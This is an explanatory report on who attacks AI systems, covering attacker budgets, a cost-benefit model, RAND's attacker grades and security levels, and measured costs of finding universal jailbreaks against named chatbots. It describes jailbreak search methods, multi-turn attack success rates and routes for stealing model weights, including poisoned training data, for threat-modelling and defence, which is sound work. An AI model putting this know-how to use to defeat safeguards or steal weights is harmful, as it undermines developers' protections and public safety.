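# Who attacks AI systems: the budgets, infrastructure and rationality of attackers, and which defences each one justifies

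## The kinds of attacker and the four quantities that separate them

Attackers target every part of an AI system: the trained model, the computers that run it, the software through which people use it and the staff who know how to build the next one. Some attackers are students using downloaded programs in their spare time, some belong to criminal groups run much like companies, and some work for intelligence services. A defence that stops a student may delay an intelligence service by only an afternoon, so choosing defences starts with a guess about who is likely to attack and what they stand to gain. Security engineers call this threat modelling. The University of Edinburgh teaches it partly through examples of defences failing: a firewall does nothing against someone who can exploit a flaw in it, preventive controls do not stop a malicious insider, and not much works against intelligence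 agencies.

### What attackers want from an AI system

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), but may be able to work it out from the weights. The developer can't monitor or restrict how the stolen copy is used. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, because a leading model's weights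 fill terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice.

Most users don't have access to the model's weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and pay by the month or by the token, and the servers use a password or secret key to identify whom to bill. Someone who steals a key can use the model at the owner's expense or sell access to others, and someone who breaks into the servers can use their computing power for other work. Unlike someone who steals the weights, the thief loses this access once the owner notices and cancels the key.

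Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. An attacker who defeats them gets the model to do what its owner forbids, without stealing anything. The usual method is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model comply with a request it should refuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev, presenting the scheme, classes these attacks as "misuse", which he defines as deliberately getting round the technical restrictions that a generative system's owner has placed on its use.

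The remaining target is knowledge of how models are built. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This knowledge is hard to protect because it is in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough for someone to let slip in conversation at a party.

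The same stolen asset can be worth far more to one thief than to another. Stolen weights give anyone with enough computers a working model immediately. A stolen training method must first be used to train a model, but a thief with chips, data and engineers can apply it to every model they build from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who obtained it before publication could have improved each later generation of their own models. A thief without a laboratory could only sell the method or use it to fill some narrow gap.

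### Four types of attacker

Script users, often called script kiddies, have little skill and run tools or prompts that other people made. Shostack's *Threat Modeling* (2014) reprints attacker profiles that Dave Aucsmith and two colleagues wrote at Microsoft between 1999 and 2003, in which the script kiddie can follow instructions but has no real knowledge of the system under attack. Script users can also buy tools they cannot make themselves. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of $200 a month, or $1,700 a year, for FraudGPT, an early chatbot that underground sellers offered to would-be fraudsters.

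Researchers look for flaws and usually report them. Anderson's *Security Engineering* lists their motives as fun, money and social conscience, the last because a reported flaw can force a company to fix its product. They belong on a list of attackers because they use attackers' methods and because script users can copy the methods they publish.

Criminal organisations want money. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, argue that better defences pushed criminals into forming something like firms. Their example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A campaign needs someone to write the program, a way to send deceptive emails and someone to answer victims' questions, and a group can divide that work. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models such a group as maximising profit over time,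 short of money and staff hours, and willing to attack any victim who pays.

State groups work for governments. Security companies often call them advanced persistent threats (APTs), meaning skilled, well-funded teams that pursue chosen targets for months or years. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, says they have large staffs, as well as networks of machines that let a government deny involvement. They are also the only attackers who can claim their work is legitimate.

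There is no agreed list of attacker types. The oldest in Shostack's collection, by Robert Barnard in 1988, has four: a 19-year-old addict, a burglar with seven convictions, a gentleman art thief and the head of a militant cell with help from a small government. In 2013 the telecoms company Verizon used its own breach data to name three types: organised crime, state-affiliated groups and activists. A 2012 list from OWASP, a web security association, had seven entries, including one for floods and meteors. Intel's library has 22, among them competitors, spies and the "irrational individual". Aucsmith's team sorted FBI attack data into eight types by skill and by motive (curiosity, fame, gain or national interest).

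The four types above are closest to Anderson's, except that he has people with personal grudges, such as stalkers, in place of the script user. The list omits activists, commercial rivals and insiders, who are people who misuse legitimate access. Insiders are left out because they may act alone or for any of the other attackers.

Shostack is wary of his own material and warns that teams that start from archetypes soon argue about what an archetype can do. They might ask, for example, whether the terrorist has a state sponsor and the use of government laboratories. That is a disagreement about resources, and they can't settle that with a label, so it makes more sense to write the resources down.

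### Opportunity cost, budget, infrastructure and rationality

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of an attacker's time, people or tools. A consultant who could bill $100 an hour gives up $4,000 by spending a 40-hour week on an attack. The student vandal in the Microsoft profiles attacks in the evenings and at weekends, and so gives up time for computer games.

Budget is the money an attacker can put into an operation before getting any return. Someone with $200 in the bank cannot rent $5,000 worth of servers, however likely the attack is to succeed. RAND's five grades of attacker have budgets ranging from $1,000 to $1 billion per operation, and Lohn mentions published estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million.

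Infrastructure is the servers, accounts, exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), access, staff and legal cover that an attacker has before the operation starts. A gang that already controls ten thousand hijacked computers can send another round of deceptive emails for almost no money, while a newcomer has to acquire the machines first. The cost of that extra round is the gang's marginal cost, which for an established attacker can be a small fraction of the cost of the first attack.

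Rationality is how closely an attacker's choices match those with the highest expected value to that attacker, meaning the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A gang that drops a well-guarded company for an easier one the same day is close to fully rational. JoLynn Dobney, another invented character in the Microsoft profiles, is far from rational because she repeatedly attacks her local library's computers to contest a 25-cent late fine.

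### The condition for attacking

An attacker who follows self-interest goes ahead when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

p × V > C + (h × w) + F

Here p is the probability of success and V is what success is worth to this attacker. C is the cash cost, h is the number of hours and w is the value of an hour. F is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting damage, so a 1% chance of losing $50,000 counts as $500.

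The inequality includes opportunity cost as w. Infrastructure lowers C and h, and legal cover can bring F close to zero. F also depends on the attacker's attitude to punishment. Bruce Schneier's *Secrets and Lies* contrasts criminals, who will risk jail, with terrorists, who are often happy to die. Budget limits C rather than being a separate term in the inequality, and it can rule out an otherwise worthwhile attack. The more rational the attacker, the better the inequality predicts their behaviour.

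Researchers have measured parts of this calculation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for instance, estimates what a budget-conscious attacker would spend on test queries before finding a jailbreak that works across most requests in a field, which is part of C. Garg and Dev expect AI to draw more people into cybercrime because it reduces the skill an attack requires, which lowers h, and makes some attacks more effective, which raises p.

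Suppose an attack costs $300, takes 40 hours, succeeds 20% of the time and carries no penalty. The four attackers differ only in what an hour of work and a successful attack are worth to them.

| Attacker | Value of an hour | Value of success | Expected gain | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script user | $5 | $3,000 | $600 | $300 + $200 = $500 | +$100 |
| Researcher | $100 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $300 + $4,000 = $4,300 | +$700 |
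| Criminal organisation | $40 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $300 + $1,600 = $1,900 | +$100 |
| State group | $100 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $300 + $4,000 = $4,300 | +$995,700 |

All four attack. The defender can now choose one of three measures: double the hours the attack takes, add $150 to its cash cost, or halve the resale price of stolen goods, for example by cancelling stolen keys so quickly that buyers stop trusting the seller. Each cell below gives expected gain minus cost.

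| Attacker | Hours doubled to 80 | Cash cost up by $150 | Resale value halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script user | $600 − $700 = −$100 | $600 − $650 = −$50 | no change, +$100 |
| Researcher | $5,000 − $8,300 = −$3,300 | $5,000 − $4,450 = +$550 | no change, +$700 |
| Criminal organisation | $2,000 − $3,500 = −$1,500 | $2,000 − $2,050 = −$50 | $1,000 − $1,900 = −$900 |
| State group | $1,000,000 − $8,300 = +$991,700 | $1,000,000 − $4,450 = +$995,550 | no change, +$995,700 |

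Doubling the hours stops everyone except the state. It adds the most cost for attackers whose time is expensive. The researcher's costs rise by $4,000 and the script user's by only $200, but that is enough to stop the script user, who had just $100 to spare. The extra $150 in cash is the same for everybody, so it stops the two attackers with thin margins, the script user and the criminal organisation, but not the researcher. Halving the resale value stops only the criminals, because the example assumes that only they intend to sell. The script user wants to use what they obtain, the researcher collects a reward from the owner, and the state wants the contents.

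The defender could also make the attack fail more often. If the success rate dropped from 20% to 15%, the expected gains of the first three attackers would fall to $450, $3,750 and $1,500, all below their costs. The state group would continue until its success rate was down to about one in 1,160. To stop it only by making the attack take longer, the defender would have to raise the time needed to nearly 10,000 hours. That is roughly five years of work for one person, but an agency with fifty people to spare could finish in five weeks.

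A defence that looked sufficient can fail against an attacker that already has infrastructure. Suppose the gang carried out its first attack before the defender reacted, kept its tools, and needs only 10 hours for the next one. That attack costs $700 ($300 plus $400 for the 10 hours), and its expected gain is $2,000. If the defence doubles the hours, the cost rises to $1,100, and the gang still attacks.

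The gang can also leave without any action by the defender. If another fraud starts to pay it $45 an hour, the original 40-hour attack costs it $2,100 and it leaves.

These results depend on the chosen numbers. If the script user had valued success at $4,000, neither the extra hours nor the extra $150 would have been enough to deter the attack. The state's result is much less sensitive to those numbers, because its expected gain is more than two hundred times its cost.

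### What the condition leaves out

Attackers act on what they believe p and V to be. A script user who thinks a tool works half the time sees an expected gain of $1,500 for a cost of $500. If the tool actually works one time in fifty, the expected gain is $60 and the attack is not worth making, but the defender still has to deal with it. The student in the Microsoft profiles even runs Windows attacks against Linux computers. Mistakes can also help the defender, as when an attacker overrates a defence and never tries.

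Curiosity and status are harder to include in this calculation. One could give fun or reputation a dollar value and add it to V. Even the library's attacker would then count as rational, but only because V had been set to whatever number made the attack worthwhile. There is also a practical problem, because making a target harder normally lowers the expected gain, but a harder target may be worth more to someone who wants to boast about the break-in.

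People who attack under orders do not make this calculation. An operator in a state agency gets the same salary whichever target the agency picks, so the opportunity given up is whatever else the agency could have done with the team. An operation may continue long after it stopped making sense because a minister is interested in it, or end while it is still productive because of a diplomatic quarrel. Lohn notes that states differ in how far they give way to diplomatic pressure, which only F in the inequality captures, and only loosely.

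The condition therefore fits criminals best. *A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* (2014) treats its attackers as maximisers of expected utility because they are after money. Even for criminals, the inputs are mostly guesses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes a rational attacker with known costs, but lists among its limitations that the attacker's objective, costs and AI-assisted abilities are unknown. Mathematical models of imperfect rationality relax the assumption that attackers always take the best option, but they still need a value for each option.

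The types of attacker also overlap. Lohn writes that criminals often live in countries that shield them from foreign police, and that the host government may direct or at least influence them. Some gangs include state hackers earning money on the side, who may use their government training in ordinary thefts. The 2014 drilling study adds that a foreign power or a rival company could hire a criminal group for sabotage. If a client offers the gang in the invented example $50,000 for success, its expected gain rises to $10,000, while its hours still cost $40 each. Doubling the hours stopped the gang when it worked for itself, but with the client's money it would still come out $6,500 ahead.

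## RAND's five grades of attacker, from $1,000 to $1 billion

RAND (2024) put numbers on attackers' resources and divided their operations into five grades to work out who could steal the weights of a leading AI model and what it would take to stop them. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same grades to the theft of knowledge about how to build models.

The grades measure operational capacity (OC) and run from OC1 to OC5. Each row below describes the most capable operation in its grade.

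| Grade | People | Time | Budget ceiling | What they have at the start | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional security skill | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks |
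| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far less skill and money | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the power to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
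| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, plus the same state powers | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The grades apply to operations, so one organisation can appear in several rows. A skilled gang that sends the same deceptive email to thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation. If it puts ten people on one company for several months, it is running an OC3 operation. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company that expects a state to attack therefore still has to guess how badly the state wants what the company has.

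The steps between the grades are uneven. An OC4 operation has ten times the people and money of an OC3 operation, but the larger change is in advantages that money can't easily buy. These include legal protection when breaking into a foreign company and the power to order a telephone network to hand over its traffic, both of which criminal groups lack. Between OC4 and OC5, the budget rises a hundredfold.

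RAND put insiders in OC3 because a solid defence against them costs about as much as one against a ten-person gang. The two sets of measures only partly overlap, so a company that wants the full OC3 defence has to buy both. By definition, each grade includes all the capacities of the grades below it. This holds for OC3 as a whole but not for some insiders, since a disgruntled researcher who can open the weights may lack the hacking skills of an OC2 attacker.

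### What an attack costs a state that already owns the tools

RAND warns that the price of breaking into a system, which people often use to judge its security, is misleading when the attacker is a state. States routinely develop and maintain attack tools and use them many times, so the marginal cost of one more attack is much lower than the full price. For example, it might cost $500,000 to buy or develop a tool that runs programs on a computer through a flaw in the Chrome browser. A state that already has the tool can still be a threat even if it would spend far less than that on an attack.

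Suppose an agency paid $500,000 for the Chrome flaw and has used it on 20 targets. That money is already spent when the agency considers a twenty-first, but it still risks losing the flaw, because a victim might notice the attack and Google might then fix the browser. If the chance of that is 2% for each use, and a replacement would cost another $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000. The attack therefore costs the agency $10,000 plus the operators' time, which is close to a fiftieth of the price the defender had in mind. The cost would be higher if the agency were saving the flaw for a more important target, because the flaw would then be worth more to it than the replacement price.

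Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not know about or has not fixed. They also cite a 2017 RAND estimate that a zero-day lasts an average of 6.9 years from when an exploit developer finds it to when an outsider discloses it.

An OC4 operation is affordable on $10 million because it relies mostly on existing tools that earlier budgets paid for. Divided among 100 people for a year, $10 million comes to $100,000 each, and four zero-days at the top price would use up the whole budget. The earlier budgets are large. The US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites.

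### How experts scored 38 ways of stealing weights

The grades describe attackers' resources, and RAND interviewed 32 experts to find out what attackers could do with them. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in security. Another four had previously worked at such companies. Six came from national security agencies, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

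RAND's researchers listed 38 attack routes in nine categories. These include outdated software, stolen passwords, bribery, hidden devices, tampering with a supplier's products and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. The researchers included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it on a real system, if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

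The experts then rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker. The rating is the rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, and the attacker may need several other routes to obtain them. Because OC3 contains such different attackers, its score for each route is that of whichever attacker is best at it, which might be an insider for one route and a gang for another.

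Scoring single operations can make weak attackers look less dangerous than they are. If twenty OC2 attackers each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. This matters most for the lowest grades, because there are many more hobbyists and lone professionals than intelligence agencies.

The scores are also too rough for the difference between a 3 and a 4 to mean much. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers settled on what they call a "center of mass" of opinion and discarded claims that known cases contradicted.

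RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible and assigns the defence against that route to the lowest security level whose attackers can manage it. For example, if a route scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the measures against it would go into security level 4. This rule is cautious, because a score of 2 out of 5 is enough to require a measure that may be expensive. The researchers then revised the levels in further rounds with the experts, partly to add backup defences in case others failed, so the final levels do not follow from the scores alone.

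Eight of the 38 routes score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A company needs the defences specific to those eight only if it worries about states as well as criminals and its own staff. RAND suspects that many firms have never considered these eight routes. Other routes are within reach of almost anyone. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

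The experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do, and more about ordinary hacking than about physical break-ins, suppliers and spies. They particularly disagreed about whether attackers have zero-days in bulk and how feasible side-channel attacks are, in which someone works out secret data from a machine's timing, power use or radio emissions.

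The public record can't settle these arguments. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates that count only detected attacks will therefore be too low for states, leaving companies with the least reliable information about the attackers who are most expensive to stop.

### What each security level adds

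The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five grades of attacker. A system at SL3, for example, should probably withstand OC3 operations. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Login with more than a password, restricted access, regular software updates, commercial security products, basic staff training | Reliable only against the most trivial attackers |
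| SL2 | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside reviews, rewards for people who report flaws | Leaves out insiders, one of the biggest risks at this level |
| SL3 | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security | Experts disagreed about details |
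| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processors that shield data while working on it, four independent layers | Considerable cost to productivity and convenience |
| SL5 | Storage on a network with no outside connection except for models in use, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top-secret government material, eight independent layers | Out of reach in 2024 |

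SL1 and SL2 mostly require the company to apply ordinary good practice everywhere. At SL3 the defenders must assume that the attacker already has some advantage they don't know about, such as a job at the company or a zero-day, so one layer of security is no longer enough. At SL4 the defenders stop trusting software and general-purpose machines at the most sensitive points and build the critical protections into hardware.

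A hardware limit on outgoing data gives the security team time to notice a theft. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy them over the network, even with complete control of the software. Some of the experts told RAND that such limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others said they would do little good and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

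A company can't make up for a gap in one place by spending more in another. If someone leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, excellent protection around the main copy won't help. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, except where a measure takes years to build and they will need it soon.

The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. One view was that SL3 already keeps out every kind of attacker, and another was that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that SL5 would require new hardware and probably help from the national security agencies.

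### When the asset is in people's heads

Most of these measures assume that a company can put its valuable asset in a few guarded places. It can do that with weights, but researchers carry their ideas home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore extended the list of attack routes from 38 to 44. The six new ones are:

- former employees
- elicitation, meaning the attacker draws out secrets in conversation
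- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- poisoned training data that leads a model to leak what it has learned about the developer's methods

Twenty experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, judged whether each route was feasible, answering yes or no. The researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. A middling score in this study can therefore mean that the experts disagreed, whereas in the 2024 study it meant a middling chance of success.

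The experts considered several routes feasible for every grade of attacker, even OC1. These routes included exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, deception of staff and tampering with the software packages that developers download. They depend mainly on the defender's mistakes, so a small budget hinders the attacker less. Ideas also lack the protection that weights get from their size. The attacker's grade therefore matters less for stealing ideas than for stealing weights.

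Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main remedy, dividing up the knowledge so that few people, and eventually nobody, can give away all of it. Their levels for knowledge are called insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the compartments become formal, with access lists and separate confidentiality agreements. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy hired into one can't read the files of another. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on the protected ideas takes place at approved sites, and the company restricts its researchers' travel and may house them on the premises.

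This hinders research, because people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts did not dispute that high security is expensive, but they disagreed about whether it is worth the money. Those with a background in intelligence mostly thought shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to each company and accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2.

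### What a single scale leaves out

The grades cover much of the previous section's condition for attacking. Each grade limits the attacker's cash (C) and hours of work (h), though AI agents could make the available hours depend less on the number of staff. The grades also describe the infrastructure that reduces the cash and hours an attack needs, and OC4 and OC5 include the legal cover that reduces the expected penalty (F). The grades give no figure for the value of an hour (w) or the value of success (V), and no measure of rationality.

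Two OC3 attackers can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same attack. Ten people working for four months put in about 6,400 hours, worth $256,000 at $40 an hour. Suppose this gives them a 10% chance of stealing a model's weights. A criminal gang that could sell the weights for $500,000 would expect to gain $50,000, which is less than the labour is worth, so it should not attack. Industrial spies whose client would otherwise spend $78 million on training a model would expect to gain the client $7.8 million, so they should. A company can use the scale to see that it would need SL3 against either group, but not to tell which one is likely to attack.

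RAND's feasibility scores combine an attacker's ability with its willingness, which makes the two hard to separate. The exercise assumes that every attacker is trying to steal the weights. RAND told its experts to count an attack as likely only if the flaw exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker would accept the costs and risks if the theft required it. A low score could therefore mean that the attacker is unable to use a route or that it is unwilling to. A state with a capable army that is unwilling to risk a war over a data centre could receive the same score for "military takeover" as a state with no such army. The two states would need watching in different ways, because the first could quickly decide to take the risk.

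Another problem is that the scale assumes that people, money, time and infrastructure rise together. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) rates six attributes separately: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five. The taxonomy also has a different purpose from RAND's scale. It is for developers testing whether a new model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon of mass destruction, and the result depends on who that person is.

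Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers and found unexplained terms such as "well-resourced". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker in any detail. Google DeepMind used one of RAND's grades, arguing that the people a model would help most with chemical or biological weapons are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as OC3 groups.

One of Zhang's example profiles is a criminal group of five with an informal leader, a budget between $50,000 and $1 million, and a time horizon of one day to one week. Its budget could place it in OC3, but it has half the people of the largest OC3 operation, and its time horizon is shorter than the several weeks allowed to a lone OC2 hacker. A defence that stretches the attack to a month would probably make this group switch to another target, while a typical OC3 gang would still have months left to continue.

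Scoring attackers on separate attributes still involves guesswork. Zhang bases the money tiers partly on what attackers actually spent, including the costs of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, which is better evidence than expert opinion. The time tiers are based partly on figures from the security company Mandiant, whose investigators found that the median intruder in 2025 had been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed. Zhang acknowledges that this is only a rough proxy for how long attackers are prepared to work. The example profile is also debatable, because it puts the criminals, who rent their infrastructure, in the tier for attackers who control their own.

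Zhang's six attributes also describe only capacity, so the taxonomy omits motive, opportunity cost and rationality, as RAND's scale does. The text of the profile says that the five criminals want money, but none of the six grades records this. The time tier shows how long they will work, but not what else they could earn in that time.

RAND knew that funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure vary separately, but merged them into five grades. Zhang's tiers allow 12,500 combinations, too many to write a set of defences for each. Five grades are few enough for a company to plan around and discuss with a government. They also suit developers' own safety policies, which require stronger security as models become more dangerous.

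Without shared levels, companies can have very different ideas of what good security means. RAND considers that acceptable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a theft would harm the public. It advises companies to choose the grade that fits best and adjust the defences wherever the expected attacker differs from the description. For Zhang's five criminals, a company might start from SL3 and prioritise defences that slow an intruder down.

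## Script users: what it costs to defeat a chatbot's safeguards with public methods

Many script users have less than $1,000, the budget RAND assigns to its lowest grade of attacker. They are very unlikely to steal a model's weights, but they may get forbidden answers from a chatbot with jailbreaks published by others. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated what this costs for the flagship models of four developers.

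### How FAR.AI tested the four models

For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They adapted them because developers tend to block exact copies of well-known jailbreaks. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand.

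The team had 360 harmful requests, split evenly between five fields: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field. A combination that worked on at least half of them went on to a second round of 24, and one that worked on half of those went on to the full 72. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

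| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations qualified as universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but more successfully, and both sets almost always did best in the same fields. A script user couldn't have chosen the expert's combinations, but could copy them if someone with the same skill posted them.

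The counts of successful attacks are probably too low. Automatic graders classified which answers were harmful enough to count. When FAR.AI compared the graders' results with human judgements of 600 answers, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. However, nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so some "successes" might have given an attacker instructions that don't work.

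Grok 4.5 did poorly except in biology, the only one of the five fields where it improved on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to say that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted copy before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards.

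### What the dollar figures include

The $58 is an average. FAR.AI divided what it had paid for requests to Grok by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop there, so the *AI Security Leaderboard* also has a second estimate, for someone who tries combinations in random order until one works:

expected cost ≈ price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

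The correction raises the estimated cost when the successful combinations are variations on one idea, because FAR.AI considers a successful combination harder to find when only one idea works than when ten separate ideas do.

The number of requests per combination depends on how the attacker searches. FAR.AI's "smart" attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. It then runs the remaining combinations through the full test of 103 requests, which is enough to be fairly sure that a jailbreak is universal. The "blind" attacker runs the full test on every combination.

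Suppose a request costs 2 cents, one combination in 50 is universal, one in ten passes the quick check, and there are no near-duplicates. The smart attacker sends eight requests for every combination and another 95 for one in ten, or 17.5 on average, and expects to pay $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 = $17.50. The blind attacker expects to pay $0.02 × 103 × 50 = $103. FAR.AI's estimates for the two weaker models show a similar gap:

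| Field | Grok 4.5, smart | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, smart | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

Outside biology, searching rationally instead of blindly saves the attacker between about $600 and $5,600. With Gemini, that saving determines whether someone with RAND's lowest budget of $1,000 can afford the search. A rational search also takes little intelligence. When FAR.AI reduced the quick check to a single request, the median cost for Gemini across the five fields was $323, compared with $3,300 for the blind attacker. A script user doesn't need to think of the check, because whoever wrote the tool can build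 it in.

The $14,200 for the models whose safeguards held is a minimum estimate. If more than about three in 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one 95% of the time, so FAR.AI calculated the cost as if three had worked. The true cost could be far higher, but even $14,200 exceeds the $10,000 budget of RAND's second grade.

The dollar amount depends heavily on which of these definitions of cost is used. For cyberattacks with Grok, FAR.AI's announcement gives $24, the average cost per jailbreak found. The estimate is $206 for one smart attacker and $954 for a blind one. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, since it stayed the same whenever FAR.AI changed its assumptions.

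The figures cover cash (C in the condition for attacking) but not labour (h × w) or the cost of building the toolkit. If the search took 40 hours, it would add $200 for a script user whose time is worth $5 an hour, more than three times Grok's $58. Writing the toolkit is a bigger obstacle, because a script user by definition can't do it.

These figures overstate the cost for other script users. Someone who wants an answer to one question doesn't need a jailbreak that works on 75% of the questions in a field. Sharing also lowers the cost per person. If one person spends $278 on a jailbreak for Gemini and posts it, and 200 others use it before Google blocks it, the cost comes to $1.39 each.

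### What patience can add

FAR.AI fixed all of its combinations in advance. It left out methods that adjust to the model's refusals, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the team deliberately did not make the test as hard as possible.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models against persistent attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Single requests succeeded against Anthropic's Claude models only a few percent of the time, but attackers who kept the conversation going succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. The success rate rose about ninefold to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova models resisted persistent attackers better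 than they resisted single requests.

Cisco counted individual successes, which are much easier to get than universal jailbreaks, and most of the models it tested were older than those FAR.AI tested. Its results still cast doubt on whether a clean leaderboard score means a patient script user would fail. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a safety start-up, also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

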